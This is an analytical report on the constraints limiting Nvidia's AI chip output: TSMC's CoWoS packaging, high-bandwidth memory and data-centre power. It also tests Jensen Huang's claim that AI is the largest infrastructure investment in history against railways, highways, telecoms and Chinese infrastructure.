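The top row agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, in which Nvidia's AI chips used 1.33 CoWoS wafers for every wafer of dies. At 22 two-die GPUs per wafer of dies and 16 interposers per CoWoS wafer, the ratio would be about 1.4. If Rubin needs the 5.5-reticle size, the ratio rises to about 2.5, and packaging capacity would have to grow by nearly 80 percent to package the same number of GPUs.

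The last column shows why TSMC wants to replace round wafers with square panels. A 310 mm panel, the size reported for TSMC's first version, has 36 percent more area than a wafer but holds twice as many of the largest interposers, because less space goes to waste at the edges. TSMC calls this method CoPoS, and *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that the company was speeding it up while also expanding CoWoS. It won't relieve the present shortage, because Wei said in July that the new line needed about another year to mature, according to LSEG.

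### Packaging capacity and Nvidia's share

Epoch AI's figures imply a CoWoS supply of about 644,000 wafers in 2025, or an average of 54,000 a month. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of a Taiwanese report from September, forecasts 130,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports market talk in July of at least 200,000 a month in 2027. These figures are rough because TSMC doesn't publish its own, but they are consistent with one another.

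Nvidia had 58.5 percent of the supply in 2025. Its share may have changed since, but the latest account, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), gives no number. It cited supply-chain sources in September who said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging, though Amazon's chip designers were getting more 3-nanometre capacity.

If Nvidia kept its 2025 share of CoWoS capacity, it would have about 76,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 2.4 times its 2025 average of 31,000. But if all of them were used for Rubin, which yields nine GPUs per wafer instead of sixteen, the number of GPUs would rise by only 36 percent. The real increase should be larger because Nvidia is still making Blackwell. The calculation helps explain how packaging could limit Nvidia's growth in a year when TSMC was adding so much packaging capacity.

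TSMC needs more equipment to raise CoWoS output substantially, because it can't get much more out of the lines it has. Yields were already above 98 percent in May, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026), so even perfect yields would add only about 2 percent.

Packaging equipment takes less time to deliver than a fab takes to build. Chen reported in July that the wait for packaging machines was seven to nine months or more, and that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders. A machine ordered in August 2026 with a nine-month wait would arrive in May 2027 and then need installing. TSMC is therefore more likely to reach 200,000 wafers a month late in 2027 than to average that over the year.

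Higher prices are unlikely to shrink the shortage. TSMC has considered charging 20 percent more for CoWoS, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. At Epoch AI's figure of $17,000 per wafer, the increase would be $3,400 per wafer. With nine GPUs to a wafer, that adds less than $400 per GPU, which is small compared with what Nvidia charges for one.

Testing can also limit output. TSMC tests dies before packaging, because one bad die can ruin an expensive package, and the finished package needs more tests. If a testing machine runs for 600 hours a month and each package takes 20 minutes, testing a million packages a month takes about 560 machines. If a more complex design needs 30 minutes, it takes about 830. Wei told analysts in July that some customers' products needed so much more testing that testing machines had run short, and that TSMC was spending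 more on the machines.

Testers, packaging and masks share 10 to 20 percent of TSMC's budget, or $6 billion to $12 billion in 2026. When an analyst asked for packaging's share alone, Wei said TSMC moved money to whichever tools were the bottleneck, sometimes in wafer production and sometimes in packaging. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell how quickly packaging will catch up, but it should help TSMC keep wafer and packaging capacity roughly balanced.

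### Why Wei welcomed a rival

Intel offers an alternative called EMIB, which joins dies with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate. The bridges sit only where two dies need to exchange data, so EMIB doesn't need an interposer under the whole package. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to help deliver power and connect the latest memory.

Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked Wei in July how TSMC would respond to EMIB-T's growing popularity. Wei replied that TSMC's packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and that he welcomed the alternative because most of TSMC's business is wafers. If Nvidia has TSMC make a die and Intel package it, TSMC loses some packaging revenue but sells a wafer that Nvidia might not otherwise have ordered.

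Another analyst asked whether packaging could give Intel a way into TSMC's wafer business. Wei said the two businesses were separate, since otherwise ASE, a large Taiwanese packaging company, would also be a competitor in wafers. This is only partly convincing, because Intel has leading-edge fabs and ASE doesn't. A customer that has worked with Intel on packaging already has engineers and contracts in place there, so it would be a little easier for it to try Intel's wafers too. Still, Wei's willingness to send business to a competitor is strong evidence that the shortage was real in July, because a supplier exaggerating a shortage to keep prices high would have no reason to praise the alternative.

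Some of the work is also going to companies that specialise in packaging and testing. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that these companies were expanding. Chen (2026) wrote in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that overflow work was also going to other foundries. AsiaAI.FYI named the American packaging company Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC as alternatives for Nvidia and the cloud companies.

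Until TSMC opens its first packaging plant in Arizona, many of the advanced dies it makes there have to go to Taiwan to be packaged into accelerators.

### How high-bandwidth memory is made

Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by thinning ordinary memory dies to a few hundredths of a millimetre and stacking them. Thousands of vertical wires run through each die, so the stack can send far more data at once than separate memory chips could. A base die at the bottom controls the flow of data. TSMC makes the base dies for SK Hynix's newest generation, HBM4, so memory also depends partly on TSMC's wafers.

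Each layer added to an HBM stack raises the risk that the stack will fail. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of bonding properly, about 89 percent of 12-layer stacks will work (0.99 to the twelfth power), and about 85 percent of 16-layer stacks. A manufacturer can therefore make plenty of good memory dies and still be short of HBM.

Only three companies make HBM in large volumes: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix has been the largest supplier. In June, its booth at the Computex trade show in Taipei displayed an Nvidia system that used its memory, according to a Taipei Times photo caption. Huang flew to South Korea at the end of his Taipei trip.

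HBM also competes for wafers with the memory in phones and computers, so demand for AI can make all memory scarce. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data. If a company moves 30 percent of its wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, the memory made from those wafers stores about a third as much data, and the company's total output falls by about 20 percent.

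### Memory supply and prices

At the Taipei dinner on 31 January, Huang said that memory supply was growing by about 100 percent a year but demand was rising even faster, according to Chang and colleagues. He probably meant HBM, or the memory that goes into AI systems, because total memory output normally grows by roughly 20 percent a year.

Memory demand can grow that quickly because Nvidia sells more GPUs and each one needs more memory. The first Blackwell GPUs had up to 192 gigabytes, and Rubin has 288. If Nvidia sells 50 percent more GPUs, each with 50 percent more memory, it needs 2.25 times as much memory in total. If supply just met demand the year before and then doubled, it would fall 11 percent short.

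The manufacturers expected the shortage. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved all of its 2026 memory output, and Micron said in December that it had agreed prices and volumes for all of its 2026 HBM. New memory fabs, like TSMC's, take years to build, so the manufacturers could do little in 2026 except improve yields and move more lines to HBM. On 5 June, Huang said that memory capacity was still very tight throughout the supply chain.

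Memory prices rose sharply. On the July call, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin. At that margin, the company sells its memory for about seven times what it costs to make, compared with twice the cost at a 50 percent margin. If its costs didn't change, moving from 50 to 86 percent would multiply its prices by about 3.6. The 50 percent starting margin is only an example, but the result is close to the fourfold or fivefold increases that Wei said TSMC would never impose on its customers.

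Memory costs were still pushing up the price of AI servers in August 2026, and in October Wei said that higher component prices were still hurting consumer products and that TSMC was therefore planning cautiously for 2027. Expensive memory raises phone prices, so phone makers sell fewer phones and need fewer 3-nanometre wafers. This helps Nvidia slightly because TSMC can use some of those wafers for AI chips, but Nvidia needs the same expensive memory to use them.

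### Connecting data centres to power

The developer of a large data centre usually starts by applying to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and power stations can supply the site. The utility may then have to build a substation or a new transmission line, which need their own permits. Large transformers often take two to four years to arrive. In northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that the biggest new projects might wait up to seven years for a connection.

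Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, usually from gas. Elon Musk's xAI brought in dozens of mobile turbines to get its first Memphis data centre running in 2024. But three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and they have long waiting lists too. In December 2025 GE Vernova expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, and planned to build about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026. At that rate the backlog would take about four years to build, and much of it is for utilities rather than data centres.

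The 55,000 Rubin racks that Wolfe Research expects Nvidia to sell in 2027 would draw almost 14 gigawatts at a quarter of a megawatt each, not counting the larger Rubin Ultra racks. Cloud companies can free up some of that power by retiring old chips. A power shortage can even increase orders, because new GPUs do much more computing with the same electricity, and replacing old ones is the quickest way to get more computing from a site that can't expand.

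In January Wei said the United States still had plenty of power for data centres, according to LSEG. He based this partly on a cloud company having planned its power supply five or six years earlier. That offers limited reassurance, because a plan made in 2020 or 2021 would not have accounted for the AI boom that followed ChatGPT.

Microsoft, one of the largest buyers, had already given a different account. In November 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his problem was now a lack of powered buildings rather than a shortage of chips, and that he had chips in storage that he couldn't plug in. Both accounts could be true, because the formula applies to each buyer separately, and a company with spare chips in Virginia can't easily send them to a competitor with spare power in Texas.

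By June, Wei seemed to take power more seriously. After TSMC's shareholder meeting, a DIGITIMES headline listed electricity and chip capacity as AI's top bottlenecks. His favourable report in October on TSMC's visits to American data centres can't settle whether power is a constraint, because TSMC visited sites already under construction, not projects still waiting for a power connection.

### Which limit holds now

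Unused supply usually builds up at the step just before the scarcest input. A packaging shortage would leave TSMC or Nvidia with unpackaged dies, a power shortage would leave finished racks in warehouses, and a chip shortage would leave powered buildings empty. Some AI hardware was sitting in warehouses in 2026 for lack of electricity, but customers were still queuing to rent chips in November, so the stored hardware can't have been enough to end the shortage.

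TSMC's inventory figures don't suggest that it has a large pile of unpackaged dies. Its inventory fell from 87 days' worth in the second quarter to 82 in the third, which the company attributed mainly to higher wafer shipments. This is weak evidence, because the figure covers every kind of chip and Nvidia may order only as many wafers as it expects TSMC to package.

Prices suggest instead that memory is the scarcest input. The supplier of the scarcest input can usually raise its price the most, and the memory company's 86 percent margin in July was well above TSMC's 67.7 percent. But TSMC deliberately charges less than it could, so the comparison overstates how much scarcer memory is.

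In early 2026 the main limit was probably TSMC's leading-edge wafers, with memory close behind. By July packaging had become the tightest of TSMC's own stages. Wei said that month that the gap between supply and demand was bigger there, and Chen said in September that CoWoS was still short. Packaging and memory are most likely to limit Nvidia at the end of 2026, but 3-nanometre wafers are also scarce and would soon become the limit again if either eased. Power already limits some buyers, but there is no good evidence that it has replaced chips as the limit across the industry.

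Over ten years the order could change, because packaging lines are the quickest of these to add, while power stations and transmission lines are among the slowest. If Nvidia alone doubled TSMC's capacity, it would order another 17 million wafers a year. Even at SemiAnalysis's high estimate of 156,000 wafers per million GPUs, those wafers would make 109 million GPUs, or about 1.5 million racks. At today's power draw, the racks would need nearly 380 gigawatts of new supply every year. The United States has about 1,300 gigawatts of generating capacity in total.

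If Nvidia only doubled its own orders from about a million wafers a year, the top of the range estimated for 2025, the added racks would need about 22 gigawatts a year. Four American companies' spending plans for 2026 would pay for close to that much, 19 gigawatts of data centres. Supplying the power would be difficult, but utilities and turbine makers would have most of a decade to prepare.

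## Whether this is the largest infrastructure investment in history

The world will probably invest about $0.9 trillion in AI data centres and their chips in 2026. That is more than the United States spent on its interstate highways over 36 years, adjusted for inflation. But American railways took a much larger share of national output at their peak, and China has invested more in infrastructure of all kinds in a single year. If Huang meant only TSMC's fabs, as his listeners in Taipei probably assumed, the claim is much further from true.

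### What Huang had called the largest

At Davos, ten days before the dinner, Huang had used the phrase for AI as a whole, which he divides into five layers, from energy to applications (Markovitz and Akram, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on how AI is becoming the next great infrastructure build*). He told Fox Business that the build-out would include chip factories as well as data centres (*Nvidia CEO says AI boom is fueling the 'largest' infrastructure buildout in history*, 2026). TSMC's fabs were therefore part of what he described, but only a small part. He was also answering people who thought AI spending was a bubble (Fortune, 2026).

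Huang also said the industry was "a few hundred billion dollars into it" and would need trillions more, according to LexisNexis' *Davos 2026* (2026). American telecoms companies spent more than a few hundred billion dollars on their networks in the late 1990s, so by his own figure the investment was not yet a record in January, and the claim was mostly a forecast.

### Counting each chip once

The same chip can appear in several companies' accounts. When a cloud company buys a Rubin rack for $7.8 million, it records that amount as an investment. Nvidia has already recorded the sale of the processors in the rack, and TSMC has recorded the sale of the wafers they came from. Adding the three figures would count the wafers three times. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes data centres as where most of the industry's capital spending ends up, so counting only what goes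 into data centres avoids the problem.

National accounts treat a fab and a data centre as two investments because both are long-lasting equipment. But TSMC recovers the cost of its fabs through wafer prices, which feed into the price of the server racks that cloud companies buy. Adding TSMC's budget to the cloud companies' spending would count part of each fab twice as a cost of AI, so this section lists the two separately below.

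*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the combined spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which is the best starting point for estimating investment in data centres. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year.

Some of that money is not for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only about 65 percent of the company's capital spending in the third quarter, and Amazon also spends on warehouses. If that share is the same for the whole year, the four companies will spend about $650 billion on data centres, including some for ordinary cloud computing.

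Other buyers add to the total. Nvidia has said in the past that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud companies. If other customers bought half of the $107.6 billion it sold in its latest quarter, and hardware is two-thirds of a data centre's cost, those customers invested about $80 billion, or 44 percent of what the four companies put into data centres in roughly the same three months. Adding 44 percent to $650 billion gives a world total of about $940 billion for 2026.

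This estimate could easily be off by $150 billion in either direction. It leaves out chips that smaller buyers get from Nvidia's competitors, and it may miss some buildings. Meta, for example, is paying 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease them once they open. Outside investors are paying the other $33 billion, which won't appear in Meta's capital spending during construction.

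Fitzgerald's numbers imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and Apricitas (2026), a newsletter on the US economy, gives $370 billion for 2025. Adding the 2026 forecast brings the three-year total to $1.35 trillion. The same adjustments for Amazon's other businesses and for other buyers give a world total of about $1.7 trillion.

Some published figures are much larger, usually because they cover more. Apricitas puts American investment in data centres, computers and software at over $1 trillion a year, or 3.5 percent of GDP. Three-quarters of that is software, much of which has little to do with AI. The figure for computers also includes ordinary office machines. To account for this, Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributes only the growth above it to AI.

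### Railways, highways and China

Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, gives the average share of US output spent on four earlier build-outs (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026, *Financing the AI Buildout*). Spending was higher in the peak years. The venture investor Tunguz puts railway spending at 6 percent of GDP in 1870 (*Just how much are we spending on AI?*). Slok puts the telecom peak at 1.2 percent in 2000 (Slok, 2026, *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*).

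Reliable dollar totals are harder to find. AI Frontier's unsigned website *Build it and they will prompt* (2026) puts the interstates at $640 billion and telecoms at $850 billion in 2025 dollars. Both figures are plausible. The US government's final estimate for the interstates, in 1991, was about $129 billion before adjusting for inflation, and according to Tunguz, telecoms companies spent $226 billion in their peak year alone. The table's totals for railways and electrification are rough calculations from Van Nieuwerburgh's percentages and historical estimates of GDP and consumer prices.

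The interstate percentages seem to include other roads. Van Nieuwerburgh's average of 1.6 percent of GDP from 1956 to 1973 totals about $230 billion in dollars of the time, far more than the whole interstate system cost.

China's statistics bureau reported infrastructure investment of 14 trillion yuan in 2017, or 17 percent of GDP, for roads, railways, water projects and public facilities. The figure excludes power stations, but it probably overstates construction because Chinese investment statistics include some land purchases. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that China spent an average of about 8.5 percent of GDP on infrastructure from 1992 to 2011. At that rate, the 2017 total would be about half as large.

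China's high-speed rail network is a closer comparison for investment in a single technology. The country has opened about 50,000 km of line since 2008. The World Bank put the average cost at $17 million to $21 million per kilometre in 2019, which would put the network's total cost at about $1 trillion.

| Build-out | Years taken | Cost in 2025 dollars | Share of output | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
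| US railways | 26 (1865–1890) | about $0.2 trillion | 2.4% average, 6% peak | Van Nieuwerburgh for years and average; Tunguz for peak; cost calculated |
| US electrification | 21 (1905–1925) | about $0.3 trillion | 1.1% average | Van Nieuwerburgh; cost calculated |
| US interstates | 36 (1956–1992) | $0.64 trillion | 1.6% average to 1973, with other roads | AI Frontier for years and cost; Van Nieuwerburgh for share |
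| US telecoms | 6 (1996–2001) | $0.85 trillion | 0.8% average to 2003, 1.2% peak | AI Frontier for years and cost; Van Nieuwerburgh for average; Slok for peak |
| Chinese infrastructure, all kinds | 1 (2017) | $1.4–2.7 trillion | 8.5–17% | McKinsey for the low figures; China's statistics bureau for the high ones |
| Chinese high-speed rail | 17 (2008–2025) | about $1 trillion | about 0.4% average | World Bank for cost per km; rest calculated |
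| AI data centres, world | 3 (2024–2026) | about $1.7 trillion | 0.8% of world output in 2026 | calculated from Fitzgerald, Apricitas and Nvidia's revenue |
| AI data centres, US only, forecast | 8 (2025–2032) | $8.2 trillion | 2.8% average | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| TSMC, all spending | 1 (2026) | $0.06 trillion | 0.05% of world output | TSMC's budget |
| TSMC, if it doubles its capacity | 10 (2026–2035) | $1.1–1.3 trillion | about 0.1% of world output | calculated in the section on fabs |

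### Money, share of output and speed

Adjusted for inflation, spending on AI has already passed that on every American build-out in the table and on China's high-speed railways, but it remains below China's total infrastructure spending. That comparison may be unfair because the Chinese total combines thousands of unrelated bridges, subways and reservoirs, though Huang's five layers also range from power stations to software, and he claimed the record for all of human history. Measured by spending, his claim is true only among build-outs that serve one technology.

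Adjusting for inflation also favours recent projects, because the American economy is now more than a hundred times larger than in 1870. Railway building in its peak year cost $18 billion in 2025 dollars, which would pay for only half a gigawatt of data centres, but it took 6 percent of the country's GDP. The same share today would be about $1.9 trillion a year. Epoch AI assumes that the United States accounts for 70 percent of investment in networking equipment. If that share holds for all AI investment, the country is investing about $660 billion in 2026, or 2 percent of its GDP.

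That is above the peak for telecoms and below the average for railways. AI investment would pass the railway average only if forecasts come true. Slok reports that analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend about 3 percent of US GDP each year from 2027 to 2029, although this includes their spending abroad. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would be about the same share.

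Van Nieuwerburgh's 2.8 percent assumes that the United States adds 200 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, four times what it had in early 2026. This would cost $8.2 trillion at his figure of $8.2 billion per 200 megawatts. The 200 gigawatts is the upper end of what developers have announced or planned, and they are likely to cancel some of it. Getting enough power would also be difficult. The total requires 25 gigawatts a year, and the spending planned for 2026 pays for only about 19. Even if all of it were built, AI's average would be less than half of the railways' peak.

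AI investment compares better with earlier projects when measured as a share of world output. The United States produced about a tenth of the world's output in 1870, so investment in its railways was around 0.6 percent of world output in their peak year, less than AI's share now. But Britain, Germany, Russia and India were also building railways. If other countries together invested half as much as the United States, railways' share would have been larger than AI's. China's reported investment in 2017 was also larger, at over 2.5 percent of world output.

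The strongest argument for AI being the largest is how fast spending on it is growing. Slok calculates that data-centre spending will rise by about 0.85 percent of GDP a year between 2025 and 2027. American housing spending rose by 0.5 percent of GDP a year in its fastest phase before the 2008 crisis, and telecoms spending by about 0.15 percent. The fund manager Vanguard also finds that AI spending has generally risen faster than spending in earlier booms, although its chart shows a much larger rise for telecoms than Slok calculates. Part of Slok's result is a forecast, but the four companies' spending has already risen by 84 percent over the past year.

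In January, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compared AI investment with earlier booms. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found that it had reached about 1 percent of US GDP by mid-2025, which they called "not particularly large by historical standards". They wrote that Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom in the 2010s were more than five times as large relative to GDP. Their data are now old, but the comparison still mostly holds. Slok projects that data-centre spending will rise by 2.5 percent of GDP between 2023 and 2027, half as much as in those booms.

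In June, however, Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) reported that the BIS's annual report showed AI dwarfing the spread of railways and the internet. The notes to the chart in BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) list a low point before each boom, such as 1843 for British railways and 2023 for AI, so the chart probably shows how much spending grew from that point rather than how large it was. On such a chart, a small industry that grows fivefold appears bigger than a large one that doubles. The chart also compares the spending of a few AI companies with all private investment in the United States in the 1920s. The BIS mentions the railways because they were a real breakthrough that attracted more money than their profits could justify.

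TSMC's fabs on their own don't come close to a record on any of these measures. The company's 2026 budget is more than three times the average annual cost of the interstates, but about a quarter of what American telecoms companies spent in 2000. Doubling TSMC's capacity would cost more than the interstates, the telecoms networks or China's high-speed railways only if the company keeps raising its budget for ten years.

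TSMC's budget is large for Taiwan, equal to 6 percent of the country's roughly $1 trillion annual output. Railway spending was about the same share of the American economy in 1870. But TSMC spends part of its budget in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and imports most of its machines.

CNA's version of the remark includes the words "of its kind", so Huang may have been comparing TSMC's expansion only with other chip-factory building programmes. If so, he was probably right, because no other foundry is expanding on anything like TSMC's scale.

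### Chips that last six years

Paul Kedrosky, an investor who writes about the economics of AI, objects to comparing AI with railways because data centres need new hardware far more often than infrastructure built to last a century. "These are not railroads", he wrote in a 2025 essay that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2025).

Google's parent company, Alphabet, says about 65 percent of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

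Suppose a company spends $100 billion in those proportions, the servers last six years, and the buildings last 25 years on average. If each part loses value evenly, the servers lose $10.8 billion a year and the buildings $1.4 billion. After six years the servers are worthless and the buildings are worth about $27 billion. A $100 billion railway that lasts 50 years loses $2 billion a year, so it is worth $88 billion after six years.

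Over a longer period, a growing share of AI spending would go to replacements. If world investment stayed at $940 billion a year, about $610 billion of it would buy servers and networking equipment. From the seventh year, all of that $610 billion would replace worn-out or outdated machines with faster ones, without adding to their number. Cumulative spending on AI would therefore overstate how much infrastructure the world owns. Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 trillion avoids this problem because it includes the cost of each new data centre only once, but the owners would have to spend more to replace many of the chips before 2032.

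The usual reply is that the building and its power connection outlast several generations of chips. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example of a 200-megawatt site, the building costs $2.2 billion, the power infrastructure $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion. When the chips wear out, the owner keeps about a third of the original investment, including the grid connection, which may have taken years to get.

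This is a fair reply, but the lasting part of the investment is not a record. A third of American AI investment in 2026 is about 0.7 percent of GDP, less than the average for any of the four earlier American build-outs. Official construction statistics suggest that the lasting share is even smaller. Apricitas found that American companies were spending about $42 billion a year building data centres in early 2026, compared with more than $270 billion on computers. The construction figure probably leaves out much of the electrical and cooling equipment that Alphabet counts as part of its data centres.

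The buildings can also become outdated. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, and fans could cool it. AI racks now draw 100 kilowatts or more and need liquid cooling, so Van Nieuwerburgh considers many existing data centres unsuitable for the newest systems. If the power drawn by each rack keeps rising, some of the halls companies are building now may need expensive refitting in ten years, though the land and the power connection would keep their value.

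Older infrastructure also included short-lived equipment. Iron rails on busy lines in the 1860s could wear out within a few years, and telecoms companies in the 1990s bought switches that were soon obsolete. The railway and telecoms spending totals include this equipment, so it would be wrong to remove chips from AI's total without adjusting the older totals too. But the tunnels, embankments and cables lasted for decades.

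Durability matters most if demand falls. When the telecoms boom ended, most of the new optical fibre in the United States was unused, but it carried internet traffic years later. If demand for AI dipped for five years, most of the GPUs that companies bought in 2026 would be near the end of their useful lives by the time demand recovered.

Fabs fall somewhere in between. Many of TSMC's machines, including those on its oldest lines, keep working long after they are fully depreciated. A fab that opens for Nvidia in 2028 could be making chips for cars in the 2040s. In that respect, the fabs Huang was asked about in Taipei are more like railways than like the data centres that will use their chips.
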